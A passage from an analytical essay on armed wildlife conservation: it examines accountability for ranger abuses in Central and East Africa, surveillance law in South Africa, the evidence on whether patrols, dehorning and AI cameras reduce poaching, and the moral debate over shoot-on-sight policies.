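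African Parks (2025) says it learned of the allegations in mid-2023. It hired Omnia Strategy, a London law firm, to investigate them and any other incidents from the previous 15 years, and Omnia brought in two human rights barristers. They examined 21 allegations over 16 months, according to CP24's *African charity linked to Prince Harry admits abuses* (2025). In May 2025 African Parks acknowledged that human rights abuses had occurred "in some incidents" and said it deeply regretted the victims' suffering.

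Accounts differ on what prompted the inquiry, but in all of them outsiders brought the allegations forward. Rainforest Foundation UK's *African Parks acknowledges multiple human rights violations* (2025) credits an investigation by the Mail on Sunday, and says that Survival International and Congolese groups had reported the abuses years earlier. The newspaper published its story in January 2024, but Omnia says its work began in December 2023, though African Parks could have known by then that the story was coming. Doughty Street Chambers' notice *Tim Cooke-Hurle and Jelia Sané complete independent investigation* traces the inquiry to claims that Survival International passed on.

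Omnia gave its findings directly to African Parks, which has not published them. MyJoyOnline reports that the charity's statement leaves out the details of the abuse. So readers can't tell which of the 21 allegations the lawyers upheld, which guards were responsible, or whether their managers knew. Some news reports said the inquiry had uncovered torture and rape, but the charity's acknowledgement was less specific.

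Keeping parts of such a report private is reasonable, since they may identify rape victims or prejudice a trial. African Parks could still have published a version without names that gave the number of allegations upheld and explained how its supervision failed. WWF published its panel's full report, but that panel did not examine whether guards had committed the crimes. Omnia did examine the guards' conduct, but its report is secret, so the public still has no findings on what individual guards did in any of these parks.

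African Parks says it has improved its safeguards over the past five years. The measures include appointing an anthropologist to support the Baka and working with local human rights groups, according to Legalbrief. These measures may well help, but only African Parks and its advisers can compare them with the failures that Omnia found. Prince Harry, the charity's best-known board member, left in August 2026, according to *Après Sentebale, le prince Harry claque une deuxième fois la porte* (Bossa, 2026).

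### Tanzania's Operation Tokomeza

Parliaments are better placed than charities to hold rangers to account, because ministers answer to parliaments, and members can ask questions without the wildlife service's permission. Parliamentary oversight had its clearest success in Tanzania. In October 2013 the government sent soldiers, police and rangers against elephant poachers in Operation Tokomeza (roughly "eradicate" in Swahili). They arrested more than a thousand people. Members of parliament soon reported that the forces were torturing villagers, raping women, burning houses and killing cattle.

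The government suspended the operation at the start of November, about four weeks after it began. A parliamentary committee then investigated and reported in December that 13 civilians had died. Four ministers, including those responsible for defence, home affairs and wildlife, lost their posts on the day of the debate.

Parliament worked much faster than any other check described here. Many of the victims were herders with representatives in parliament, and the complaints came from the ruling party as well as the opposition, so ministers could not easily dismiss them. Parliament could also threaten the ministers' jobs. But removing a minister does not establish which soldier tortured whom or compensate a family. The suspension may also have allowed more poaching. A deputy minister said that poachers killed 60 elephants in the two months after it, compared with two in October.

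### Uganda's inquiry in 2026

In August 2026, the deputy speaker of Uganda's parliament gave a committee 45 days to investigate conflict between people and wild animals, including compensation and the share of park income that goes to local people, according to Uganda Online's *Uganda Deploys Electric Fences to Tackle Human-Wildlife Conflict* (2026). During the inquiry, people living near the parks also described violence by rangers.

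The committee reported on 13 October. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) describes the committee's most serious case, from Nwoya district. A member of the Koyo clan there said that 11 people had died or gone missing in park-related incidents over three years and that nobody had recovered the bodies. The committee had not verified this claim. It asked the police and the Uganda Human Rights Commission to investigate reported incidents in three districts, including Nwoya, and to submit their findings within six months.

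The Uganda Wildlife Authority replied that most deaths inside parks result from confrontations between rangers and armed poachers. Even if that is true, some of the killings could still be unlawful, and it doesn't explain why families have no bodies to bury. The tourism minister, Susan Nakawuki, said that more than 1,000 rangers had been killed, injured or traumatised in encounters with poachers. That figure combines deaths with much less serious harm, so we can't tell from it how often poachers kill rangers, but it is a reason why an investigation has to examine both sides' accounts.

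The committee had already struggled to get officials to attend. The ministry missed a hearing in September because its staff were preparing for a tourism celebration, and members complained that such absences were frequent, allAfrica reported.

The choice of investigator is a bigger problem. A week after the committee's report, parliament debated the state of the human rights commission. Parliament of Uganda's *Members of Parliament (MPs) call for disbandment of leaders* records that the commission had held no tribunal since November 2025. Its chairperson, acting alone, had closed more than 215 complaints between January 2023 and March 2026, some after people had waited over ten years. Parliament called for new leaders. Unless the commission recovers quickly, much of the work in Nwoya will fall to the police, who belong to the same government as the rangers.

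Tanzania's parliament had stopped an operation, and Uganda's tried to do the same at Mount Elgon, another Ugandan park. On 15 October the speaker ordered the wildlife authority to halt evictions in a dispute over the park's boundary. Five days later a local member of parliament said that operations had continued and that four people had since been shot, one fatally. According to Parliament of Uganda, Nakawuki answered that the prime minister would consult the president about telling the authority to pause for a month. The speaker's order apparently had no effect without the president's support. The shooting, like the deaths in Nwoya, still needs an investigation.

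### The Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega

Courts, unlike parliaments and charities, can decide who has a right to the land. In the 1970s the government of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo expelled the Batwa from Kahuzi-Biega, a forest in the country's east, to make a park for gorillas. The evicted families spent years seeking a remedy in Congolese courts. In 2015 Minority Rights Group and a Congolese organisation took the case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints that states have broken the African human rights charter.

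The Commission ruled in favour of the Batwa in 2022 but did not publish its decision until 2024. It found that the eviction had violated their rights, including those to property, culture and natural resources, and called on the government to apologise, pay compensation and return their land. It also rejected the idea that protecting the forest required their removal. The decision went further than the ruling by Uganda's Constitutional Court, which had left another court to decide the remedy for the Batwa of Bwindi.

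The case did not protect the Batwa while it was pending. Some families moved back into the park in 2018, and guards and soldiers drove them out again. A Minority Rights Group investigation in 2022 reported that at least 20 Batwa had been killed in these operations.

The government has not carried out the decision. *The first people of the forest still hunted* (Clayton, 2026) describes Batwa who remain displaced from the park and face violence and exploitation by armed groups. The Commission can only make recommendations and has no police or budget to enforce them. War has since made the decision harder to carry out, because M23 rebels captured the nearby city of Bukavu in February 2025 and the government can't return land it doesn't control. But the government also didn't return the land in the half a year or so between the decision's publication and the fall of the city.

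People shot by rangers often face an obstacle at an earlier stage. In Assam, the police can't open a case until the government has accepted a finding against the guard.

### How long each check took

The table counts from the earliest warning on record, which in some cases came well after the first abuses.

| Case | Earliest recorded warning | Who brought it forward | First concrete result | Delay |
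|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWF in Cameroon | 2008 | Survival International, later journalists | Action plan, 2016 | 8 years |
| WWF in Salonga | December 2016 | WWF field staff, then campaign groups | Action plan, April 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
| African Parks in Odzala | Mid-2023, by its own account | Survival International, the Mail on Sunday | Acknowledgement, May 2025 | Nearly 2 years |
| Operation Tokomeza | October 2013 | Members of parliament | Suspension, November 2013 | About 4 weeks |
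| Killings alleged in Nwoya | October 2026 | Residents, through a committee | None so far | – |
| Kahuzi-Biega | Complaint filed in 2015 | Minority Rights Group and a Congolese partner | Decision published, 2024 | About 9 years |

Only the suspension in Tanzania clearly changed what armed men were doing. WWF's reforms changed how the charity decides whom to support and probably made some guards more careful, but at Salonga much remained undone even after there was a plan. The decision on Kahuzi-Biega established a right that nobody has enforced.

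Insiders do sometimes report abuse, as WWF's field staff did in Salonga, but their managers acted only after outsiders had made the same allegations. This is worrying for remote parks, where journalists rarely go and campaign groups may have no contacts. The known cases are also probably a poor guide to how common abuse is, since they come mainly from places where somebody was able to expose it.

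### Data law in South Africa

Surveillance is harder to expose than a beating, because people may never learn that a camera recorded them. Two South African laws should help, one on access to official records and one on personal data.

South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act gives a public body 30 days to answer a request, or longer if it formally extends the deadline. None of the four bodies that Ngwenya asked about park surveillance data formally refused. The environment department and SANParks acknowledged the requests but did nothing more. The North West Parks Board passed its request around internally from 21 October 2025 to 28 January 2026 without giving a substantive answer. The Act treats this kind of silence as a refusal, so an applicant can challenge it, but has to guess what to argue against because the agency hasn't given the reasons that a formal refusal must include.

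The second law, the Protection of Personal Information Act, applies to information about identifiable people, including what a drone records. *The drones are already in the air* (Marais, 2026) points out that the Act is already in force, though few people have noticed that it covers drones. The Act ordinarily requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specific purpose, keep it no longer than necessary and protect it. These rules would suit a plate reader that stores records of thousands of journeys unrelated to poaching.

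Anti-poaching work may escape them in two ways:

- Under section 37, the Information Regulator, which enforces the act, may exempt an organisation if the public interest substantially outweighs the harm to privacy. Security, crime prevention and research all count as public interests.
- Under section 6, the act does not apply when a public body processes data to prevent or detect crime, provided that other legislation has adequate safeguards.

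Section 37 at least requires an outside regulator to consider each exemption, but section 6 does not. Under section 6, a parks agency could decide for itself that its surveillance falls outside the act, and anyone who disagreed would have to find out about the surveillance and then challenge it.

Nerushka Bowan, a technology lawyer, told Ngwenya that section 71 of the act requires an explanation of automated outcomes, and that the authority using the data is liable, not the company that made the software or the donor that paid for it. But the section covers decisions based solely on automated processing. When software makes a prediction or sends an alert, a person still decides whether to send a patrol, so an agency could argue that section 71 doesn't apply, even if that person approves every alert without question. Bowan also warned that the act does not directly deal with bias, misidentification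 or false accusations.

### Proposed rules for monitoring technology

Chris Sandbrook, who led the camera-trap survey, and six colleagues proposed a more specific set of rules in 2021, in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data*. They ask conservationists to:

1. recognise that monitoring technology can affect people;
2. use it only where it is necessary and in proportion to the problem;
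3. assess all its possible effects on people beforehand;
4. consult the people it may observe or affect, and seek their consent;
5. be transparent and accountable about its use;
6. respect people's rights and vulnerabilities;
7. protect the data to safeguard privacy.

Several of these measures would have made a difference at Corbett. If only a few trained staff had been able to open pictures of people, the young men who shared the photograph of the woman would probably never have seen it. Consultation might have moved the cameras away from places where women gather firewood.

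Consent is the most difficult principle to apply to anti-poaching work. Rangers can't ask poachers for permission to watch them, and a camera will soon be stolen if everyone knows where it is. A park could instead ask a village to agree to general rules, such as where cameras may never be placed and who may see pictures of villagers, without revealing where each camera is. People can also disagree about proportionality, since a manager who has just lost five rhinos will judge it differently from a woman who wants to collect wood in private.

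Sandbrook and colleagues call their principles provisional and say they need testing. The principles are also voluntary, but a donor could make them a condition of paying for cameras or software. The donor could also require the park to delete pictures of people after a fixed period unless an investigator needs them. The park would then have to let someone from outside inspect the access logs, because villagers cannot find out for themselves who has looked at their pictures.

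## Whether force and surveillance reduce poaching

Ranger patrols probably reduce poaching where rangers visit often, although the evidence is thin given how many parks depend on them. AI tools can help rangers find snares and poachers, but nobody has yet shown that fewer animals die as a result. There is no good evidence on whether lethal force itself reduces poaching, because its use has always coincided with other changes. The strongest single result is for dehorning, with poaching falling by about three-quarters when reserves around Kruger sawed off their rhinos' horns.

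### The deterrence model

Economists usually treat poaching as a gamble, following an analysis of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968. A person goes ahead if the expected gain exceeds the chance of capture times the penalty:

payment × (1 − p) > p × penalty

Suppose a syndicate offers $10,000 for a rhino's horn to someone who could otherwise earn $1,500 a year, and the chance of capture, p, is 5%. If prison costs the poacher only lost wages, a five-year sentence is a penalty of $7,500.

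| Situation | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Goes poaching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% capture, 5-year sentence | $9,500 | $375 | Yes |
| 5% capture, 10-year sentence | $9,500 | $750 | Yes |
| 5% capture, death (40 years of lost wages) | $9,500 | $3,000 | Yes |
| 60% capture, 5-year sentence | $4,000 | $4,500 | No |
| Payment cut to $1,000, 12% capture, 5-year sentence | $880 | $900 | No |

Doubling the prison sentence adds only $375 to the expected penalty. Poverty weakens the threat further, because someone who earns half the lawful wage loses half as much in wages during any prison term but receives the same payment for poaching.

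Most people value their lives at far more than their future wages, so the table understates the fear of death. But a 5% risk of death deters only people who value their lives at more than $190,000 ($9,500 ÷ 0.05). A syndicate needs only a few recruits who are desperate or think they won't be killed.

A shoot-on-sight policy may also make punishment more likely. Arrests in Kaziranga carried little threat because courts were not convicting poachers, but guards can shoot poachers without a trial. Courts that reliably convicted poachers would also make punishment more likely, without killing anyone.

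### Messer's case for shoot-on-sight

In *Protecting endangered species*, the economist Kent Messer (2010) used a model of this kind to explain why international trade bans often fail to stop poaching. Where black markets exist and lawful wages are low, poachers have so little to lose that fines and prison do little to deter them. The model suggests that shoot-on-sight may then be the only viable policy.

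Messer also compared elephant numbers between 1984 and 2002. According to the summary in *Organized crimes against nature*, estimated elephant populations grew in Kenya and Zimbabwe after they adopted shoot-on-sight policies, but declined in African countries that did not, even after the 1989 international ivory ban.

The comparison is suggestive, but both countries changed other policies at about the same time. Kenya replaced its wildlife department with a better-funded agency around 1990, and Zimbabwe began sharing income from wildlife with villages.

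The word "only" also depends on treating wages and the price of horn or ivory as fixed. A government that can raise wages or reduce the reward has other options. The argument holds only if poachers know the risk and respond to it, rangers meet them often enough to make the threat real, and rangers can tell a poacher from someone looking for lost cattle, which they have failed to do in Kaziranga.

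### Why patrol records mislead

Rangers who patrol more find more snares, even if the number of snares hasn't changed. Managers therefore often divide the number of snares found by patrol effort. Suppose a park increases its patrols from 100 to 200 a month and its finds rise from 50 snares to 80. The rate has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4 snares per patrol. The patrols could have deterred hunters, or hunters may have set fewer snares because the antelope had migrated.

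Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, simulated poachers and patrols to test which measures of deterrence were reliable. Plotting finds per patrol against the amount of patrolling sometimes indicated deterrence where there was none and sometimes missed real deterrence. It worked much better to compare changes over time, checking whether finds per patrol dropped in the period after patrols increased. This method was reliable in the simulations as long as the researchers knew roughly how quickly poachers react.

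Dancer, Keane and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data*, applied it to 7,082 real patrols in four parks in Africa and Southeast Asia. After patrolling increased, snaring fell in one park and rangers met fewer people in two parks. The researchers couldn't tell whether the poachers had given up or gone elsewhere.

Patrols can also miss poaching almost completely. *Acoustic Monitoring Confirms Significant Poaching Pressure of European Turtle Doves* describes 100 patrols by the forest services of two Greek islands in spring 2021. The patrols made no arrests, and the only sign of poaching they reported was distant gunfire, on ten patrols. Seventeen patrols went to places where sound recorders confirmed poaching that season. A sensor that doesn't depend on where rangers go can therefore help check whether patrols work, even if it never leads to an arrest.

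National figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. Annecke and Masubelele (2016), in *A Review of the Impact of Militarisation*, report that rhino poaching in South Africa rose almost fifteenfold between 2008 and 2014, the years of Kruger's military build-up. The rise doesn't show that the build-up failed, because the government sent soldiers in response to rising poaching and nobody knows how many rhinos would have died without them.

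### Patrols in the Serengeti and Rwanda

Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, looked for studies that compared wildlife numbers with and without patrols. Only 15 of the 57 studies they considered were usable. Wildlife tended to be more abundant where or when there were patrols, but parks usually had other measures in place, so the researchers could not confirm that patrols were the cause.

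Donors have paid for little research that could settle the question. According to a World Bank analysis cited by UNODC (2024), the UN's drugs and crime office, 46% of funding to combat wildlife crime went to managing protected areas and 6% to research and assessment.

In Tanzania's Serengeti National Park, one of the best-known cases, enforcement collapsed after 1977. Ray Hilborn and colleagues argued in 2006 that the rise and fall of patrols explained the changes in the park's animal populations. They estimated that after the collapse, poachers killed 58% of the rhinos, 30% of the elephants and 15% of the buffalo each year. At that rate, 100 rhinos would fall to about 7 in three years, not counting births.

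Young, Gerber and D'Agrosa (2007), in *Wildlife Population Increases in Serengeti National Park*, replied that buffalo might have recovered because a drought had ended, and noted that their numbers grew between 1985 and 1993, when patrols were far fewer than later. Hilborn and colleagues answered that buffalo had never increased by more than 8% a year, so they couldn't have recovered while poachers were taking 15%. They accepted that trade bans had probably made poaching elephants and rhinos less profitable.

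The trade bans can't explain the buffalo's recovery, because people hunted buffalo for meat. But the steepest increase in patrols came after 1993, and Hilborn reports that poaching had already fallen by 1990. The Serengeti is therefore better evidence that removing most enforcement is disastrous than that adding patrols to a functioning system helps. The collapse in animal numbers may also have had another cause, since Tanzania's economy was declining and more people needed the meat.

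The evidence from Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda is more precise. Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues (2018), in *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?*, analysed ten years of records from 17,785 patrols. They divided the forest into 1,169 sites of up to one square kilometre and estimated how often threats such as snares and poachers' camps disappeared from a site or came back. Their estimates allowed for missed threats, because a single patrol had only a 10% chance of detecting a threat that was present.

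Threats returned to a clear site with a probability of about 40% a year. If this stays constant, the share of sites under threat eventually settles at:

return ÷ (return + disappearance)

| Ranger visits to a site each year | Chance that threats disappear within a year | Share of sites under threat in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 85% |
| 20 | 20% | 67% |
| 50 | 57% | 41% |

The last column, a rough calculation from the published rates, suggests that patrols make a real difference but that even weekly visits leave much of the forest under threat. The average site had about 11 visits a year. Some threats disappeared because rangers removed the snares, which helps animals whether or not it deters anyone.

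Reducing poaching through more patrols quickly becomes expensive. *Optimal allocation of law enforcement patrol effort to mitigate poaching activities* calculates that cutting poaching risk in Nyungwe by 5% would take 622 patrol visits a year, at a cost of $49,760. A 60% cut would take 15,560 visits, or about $1.2 million at the same price per visit, so a reduction 12 times as large would cost 25 times as much.

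### Parks that African Parks took over

*Private management of African protected areas improves wildlife and tourism outcomes* (Denny, Englander and Hunnicutt, 2024) examines 22 protected areas that governments handed to the charity African Parks between 2003 and 2022. It compares the change in each area after the handover with the change over the same years in 123 government-run areas that the charity had identified as suitable for future management.

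Elephant poaching fell by 15.3 percentage points relative to the government-run areas, or about 35% of their average. Bird counts rose by about 37%. Poaching had been getting worse in the areas African Parks took over, so the true effect on elephants may be larger.

The survey data on management are limited, but they show a clear improvement only in monitoring and enforcement, which is African Parks' priority. This makes enforcement a likely reason for the decline in poaching. But African Parks also brought money, aircraft, new managers and jobs, so the decline can't be credited to armed rangers alone.

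The study also found that the chance of any attack on civilians in or around a protected area in a given year rose by 7.7 percentage points, almost half the average chance in the government-run areas. This evidence is weaker, since the number of attacks did not clearly change, and parks in war zones probably account for most of the increase. Denny and colleagues suggest that armed groups who lose income from a park may attack villagers instead. If so, enforcement can endanger people even when rangers behave well.

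### Dehorning around Kruger

*Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared anti-poaching measures in 11 reserves in and around Kruger from 2017 to 2023. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there over those seven years, about 6.5% of the population each year. The reserves spent at least $74 million protecting rhinos in the first five years, mostly on rangers, tracking dogs, access controls and cameras.

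Eight reserves also dehorned rhinos. A vet sedates the animal and cuts off both horns above the growth plate, which is painless but has to be repeated about every 18 months as the horns regrow. Seven of the reserves dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two, at three different times between 2019 and 2022. Poaching dropped abruptly after dehorning, by an estimated 78% (95% interval 38% to 92%). Something else is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the reserves started at different times and did not abruptly change their other measures.

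Dehorning used only 1.2% of the budget. Each operation cost $570, or about $380 a year per rhino, while the reserves spent $3,120 a year protecting each rhino.

The researchers found no statistical evidence that any of the other ten measures reduced poaching. This doesn't prove that the measures failed, because reserves had introduced them at different times and in different combinations, and the results are consistent with some benefit. But the lack of a visible effect is still striking, given that enforcement led to more than 700 arrests, about one for every three rhinos killed. Several of the researchers worked for the reserves and had no obvious reason to play down enforcement.

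Kuiper and colleagues blame poverty, corruption and weak courts. Suspects often got bail, and staff told syndicates where rangers and cameras were. Such leaks can help poachers avoid cameras, but they can't undo dehorning. The reserves dismissed 129 employees who had failed lie-detector tests, although such tests are unreliable and some of those people may have been innocent. In *Illegal Hunting and Bushmeat Trade around Save Valley Conservancy*, a study from Zimbabwe, 61% of illegal hunters considered the anti-poaching units ineffective, and some said that rangers took bribes or told them where to hunt.

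Dehorning has limits too. Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos, nearly all of them in Kruger in 2022 and 2023. In those two years, they killed horned and dehorned rhinos there at similar rates. Only about half of Kruger's rhinos had been dehorned recently, and dehorning leaves 5 to 15 centimetres of horn. Some syndicates may also have moved to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, where rhinos still had their horns.

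The researchers think that reserves still need enforcement, since poachers who faced no risk would probably come for the stumps. The deterrence example also supports enforcement, because a 12% chance of capture deters a poacher offered $1,000 but a 5% chance does not.

### Detection cameras, drones and predictions

The Kruger study is also one of the few to test whether detection cameras lower poaching rates. The reserves had 671 cameras of seven types. The cameras with AI detected many poachers, sometimes before they had killed anything, but reserves and periods with more camera coverage did not have clearly less poaching. The data were noisy, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

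There is less evidence that drones reduce poaching. Rangers in the Maasai Mara find them useful, but nobody knows how much poaching there would have been without them. Reserves could test drones cheaply by flying them only in randomly chosen weeks and using sensors that run all the time to compare the number of incursions in weeks with and without flights.

The evidence for software that plans patrols is better, but it is only about finding poaching and doesn't show that animal numbers rose. Tests of PAWS, the prediction program, showed that it could rank places by the chance of finding snares. Ecologists from the University of York tested a different method for choosing patrol areas in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, and *Poaching patrol* (2016) reports that it also helped rangers detect more threats.

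### Whether shooting saved Kaziranga's rhinos

Kaziranga is the strongest apparent success for lethal force. Its rhinos recovered from a few dozen to about 2,400, despite their valuable horns and the armed gangs nearby. Poachers killed roughly 0.7% of them a year between 2010 and 2016, compared with 6.5% in the reserves around Kruger. The guards surely deserve some of the credit.

It is much less clear that the guards' readiness to shoot reduces poaching. Most of the recovery in rhino numbers came before Assam's government protected guards from prosecution, as the park already had about 2,000 rhinos in 2009. Bans on hunting, protected grassland and ordinary patrols could explain much of that recovery. If the legal protection had deterred poachers quickly, poaching should have fallen after 2010, but it increased. It also hardly changed in 2016, after the two years in which guards killed the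 most people.

Poaching later fell almost to zero. The policy may have contributed as its reputation spread, but other changes could also explain the decline. Several armed groups in the nearby Karbi hills signed a peace agreement in 2021, and guards had better weapons by then. Poaching also fell substantially in South Africa after 2014, without Assam's form of immunity, so weaker demand for horn may have helped in both places.

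Grist compared Kaziranga with South Africa in 2010. In Kaziranga, poachers killed 5 rhinos and guards killed 9 poachers. South Africa, which allowed guards to shoot only in self-defence, lost 333 rhinos and killed 5 poachers. But South Africa had about ten times as many rhinos, so its poaching rate was only six or seven times Kaziranga's. If Lunstrum's disputed count of suspected poachers killed in Kruger is even roughly right, South African forces were soon killing many more people than Kaziranga's guards, while poaching kept rising.

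Botswana's record is also mixed. *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures* reports that elephant poaching intensified between 2014 and 2018, just after the environment minister said that poachers might not go home alive. The review lists this increase under Botswana's ban on hunting, which began in 2014. Rhino poaching became much worse after the government took military weapons away from its wildlife department in 2018, which fits the claim that force had been working. But the army continued to patrol, and syndicates were looking for new targets as South Africa's rhinos became scarcer.

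To find out whether shoot-on-sight orders reduce poaching, researchers would need to compare similar parks with different rules on shooting. Messer's comparison of countries is the closest anyone has come, but it can't separate the effect of a shoot-on-sight order from the effects of the extra rangers, money and political attention that came with it.

### Community conservancies in Namibia

Namibia took a different approach on much of its land. In the early 1980s, village headmen in the dry north-west appointed local men as game guards to watch for poachers and report them. Since 1996, people living on communal land have been able to form conservancies, which manage the wildlife and keep income from tourism and legal hunting. More than 80 conservancies now cover about a fifth of the country.

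In the deterrence model, a conservancy raises what people earn without poaching and gives neighbours a reason to report poaching. Namibia's elephants increased from about 7,500 in the mid-1990s to more than 20,000, and black rhinos survived in the north-west on unfenced land where people also keep livestock.

These successes are as hard to explain as Kaziranga's. The recovery in the north-west also followed the end of a severe drought and of the war for independence, and some elephants move in from neighbouring countries. In 1989, Namibia became the first country to dehorn rhinos to protect them. Etosha, a state park with armed protection, has lost more rhinos in some recent years than the communal lands, but it has many more rhinos.

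A survey of conservation staff in South Africa, *Conservation Practitioners’ Perspectives on Management Responses to Poaching*, found that protected areas with community programmes had lower odds of reported poaching, while electric fences made no independent difference. The survey asked only whether poaching had occurred, not how much. The programmes may have reduced poaching, or they may have been easier to run where community relations were already good and poaching was rare.

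Many successful projects combine community work with patrols. In *Evaluating synthetic substitutes to reduce illegal harvesting and support species recovery*, 16 of 22 people interviewed about the recovery of leopards around Zambia's Kafue National Park called patrols a key cause. They also thought hiring scouts from local communities was vital, because residents then supported the patrols and reported offences sooner.

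## The moral case for armed conservation and the case against it

Even good evidence that patrols reduce poaching would not settle whether rangers should have military weapons or when they may use them. Conservationists and social scientists argued about this publicly in 2017. They disagreed less about criminal gangs than their tone suggested, and their harder disagreements were about people who hunt for food, the history of the land, and how much an emergency can excuse.

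### The case for armed rangers

Niall McCann, a biologist at the conservation group National Park Rescue, made the moral case for armed conservation in an October 2017 commentary for Mongabay. McCann treats a park's animals as public property, so killing one is theft from the state, and extinction is theft from future generations. Police may use guns to defend a bank or a farm even if the robbers are poor, and McCann finds it absurd to deny rangers guns against armed poachers. In McCann's view, arming rangers doesn't put animals above people, since nobody concludes that gold is worth more than a life when police shoot an armed robber.

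The argument is stronger for wildlife than for gold, because nobody can recover an extinct species. In *Saving Nature, Feeding People and Ethics*, the philosopher Robin Attfield (1998) points out that saving the last few animals of a species also saves the possibility of all their descendants, so their deaths are a greater loss than the deaths of the same number of common animals. For a species losing animals as fast as the Javan rhino recently did, a programme that reduces poverty over twenty years would come too late.

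Jooste and Ferreira similarly describe militarized law enforcement in Kruger as a way to gain time for more lasting solutions, mainly jobs and the disruption of organised crime. They add that an agency has a duty to protect the staff it sends to do dangerous work. An unarmed patrol such as the Black Mambas can find snares and report intruders, but someone else then has to confront a gang armed with rifles.

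This is a strong case for armed police in parks, but it doesn't extend to shoot-on-sight orders. Police may not shoot a bank robber just for running away with the gold. McCann seems to accept this limit, and wants independent bodies to oversee rangers as they do the police and prosecutors to charge those who commit atrocities. The charity Save the Rhino funds anti-poaching programmes but accepts lethal force only in self-defence and as a last resort, partly because a live poacher can tell investigators who ordered the horn.

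McCann overstates the urgency. The commentary cites a 2016 WWF report as showing that 58% of all wildlife had "been killed" in fifty years. The figure was the average decline in the vertebrate populations that WWF tracked. The most common threat to those populations was habitat loss, which armed patrols can only partly prevent.

### Who owned the gold

Rosaleen Duffy, McCann's main target, replied in Mongabay that poaching is a crime but that the law is not neutral, because colonial governments wrote many of Africa's wildlife laws to separate people from animals. In a third Mongabay commentary, doctoral students Leejiah Dorward and Paul Barnes reversed the bank analogy. In their version, the bank stole the gold, made laws that let only colonial elites use it, and authorised lethal force against the original owners.

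The history is largely right, but it supports some poachers' claims much more than others'. The Batwa have a claim to the forests that governments took from them, and probably to hunt there, while a trafficking syndicate has no claim to a rhino's horn. Dorward and Barnes accept that organised trafficking requires robust policing, but object to using the same methods on people who hunt for food. McCann writes mostly about rhinos and elephants, but the commentary calls any killing of wildlife in a national park theft, so Dorward and Barnes's objection is fair.

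### What Duffy and colleagues claim

*Why we must question the militarisation of conservation* (Duffy, Massé and colleagues, 2019) brought the criticisms together. Its ten authors include Lunstrum and Simlai, whose fieldwork in Kruger and Corbett supplies some of the evidence. The authors deliberately leave the case for armed conservation to others.

Some critics hold that militarized conservation is fundamentally unjust even where it saves animals. This is a moral claim, so data on rhino numbers could not refute it. But most of their more specific claims are at least partly empirical.

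Duffy and colleagues argue that armed conservation treats poverty and dispossession as crime. Armed patrols, they say, respond to poaching but neglect its causes, including inequality and anger over lost land. McCann replies that poverty drives many crimes, and that governments have to police them while working on the causes.

How much poverty contributes to poaching is an empirical question. A 2017 review that Duffy worked on for the British government found that people had assumed the link but not proved it, and that it was unclear whether absolute or relative poverty mattered more. The critics therefore can't promise that reducing poverty would end poaching. Even if patrols worked perfectly, there would still be the moral question of whether a state may punish people for hunting on land it took from them.

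**Armed conservation divides people into enemies and informers.** Fundraisers often present rangers as heroes and poachers as villains. Duffy and colleagues cite Virunga, where appeals repeated the number of rangers killed but rarely mentioned that other people had died or that rangers had destroyed homes and fields during operations. Parks also recruit informers in nearby villages, which spreads mistrust and in some areas has led to violence between neighbours. The charities involved may not know how to keep informers' names secret.

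McCann answers that informers and surveillance are standard police methods, and calls their use professionalization rather than militarization. The safeguards matter more than which label is used. In the 1980s a private military company ran Operation Lock, a sting against wildlife traffickers that WWF-International helped to fund. The company also collected intelligence on anti-apartheid activists for the South African state. Nobody seems to have measured how often informing leads to harm, but a charity that can't protect its informers shouldn't recruit them, however useful they are.

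**Armed conservation harms rangers.** Duffy and colleagues report rising rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among Kruger's rangers, many of whom did not join to fight. Rangers who object may fear for their jobs. Senior staff in Kruger were judged mainly on whether they reduced the number of rhinos killed per day. The critics argue that such pressure can lead to excessive force and even torture, as it did in Tanzania.

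Jooste and Ferreira reply that the authorities now provide counselling, support for rangers' families and repeated training in the rules on using force. They would also say that the poachers brought the danger. The disagreement is almost entirely empirical, because both sides agree that employers should protect rangers. To test whether militarization harms rangers' health, researchers would have to compare rangers in militarized units with rangers who have less training and fewer weapons but face similar gangs.

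**It loses local support.** Duffy and colleagues argue that force alienates the people on whom conservation depends in the long run. Jooste and Ferreira challenge this claim most directly, objecting that the studies of Kruger rely on interviews and selected quotations and don't try to rule out other explanations, such as resentment left over from evictions and apartheid. The criticism is fair, since nobody seems to have measured attitudes before and after the build-up.

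Jooste and Ferreira's own evidence has problems too. When SANParks revised Kruger's management plan, 5,762 people took part in its meetings. Jooste and Ferreira report that none of the feedback on law enforcement was negative, and that participants listed safety and poaching among their main concerns and asked for more rangers. But people who are afraid of rangers may not say so at a meeting held by the rangers' employer.

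Jooste and Ferreira also estimate how many people anti-poaching work could alienate. They start with the 7,500 people whom investigators had linked to poaching, and assume that each has a household of up to four and a circle of 15 friends:

7,500 × (4 + 15) = 142,500 people

This is about 4.5% of the 3.2 million people in the municipalities next to the park on the South African side. By the same method, an estimated 7.0% to 7.4% benefit from the park. The calculation counts only poachers and those close to them as people who could resent the patrols. That is clearly too narrow in Justicia and Huntingdon, where most of the people surveyed reported armed raids.

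Duffy and colleagues also claim that weapons and training can make a war worse. In the Central African Republic, the European Commission paid for the paramilitary training of a park guard who later became a leader of the Seleka rebels, and many other foreign-trained guards joined them. McCann thinks foreign organisations are often better placed than governments to train rangers. They may be more skilled at it, but they can't control whom the rangers fight for afterwards.

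### Applying just war theory

Some supporters of shoot-to-kill policies argue that anti-poaching is literally a war. In *Live by the gun, die by the gun*, Mogomotsi and Madigele (2017) defend Botswana's policy by describing parks as war zones and arguing that the law of armed conflict lets a state kill poachers as it would enemy fighters.

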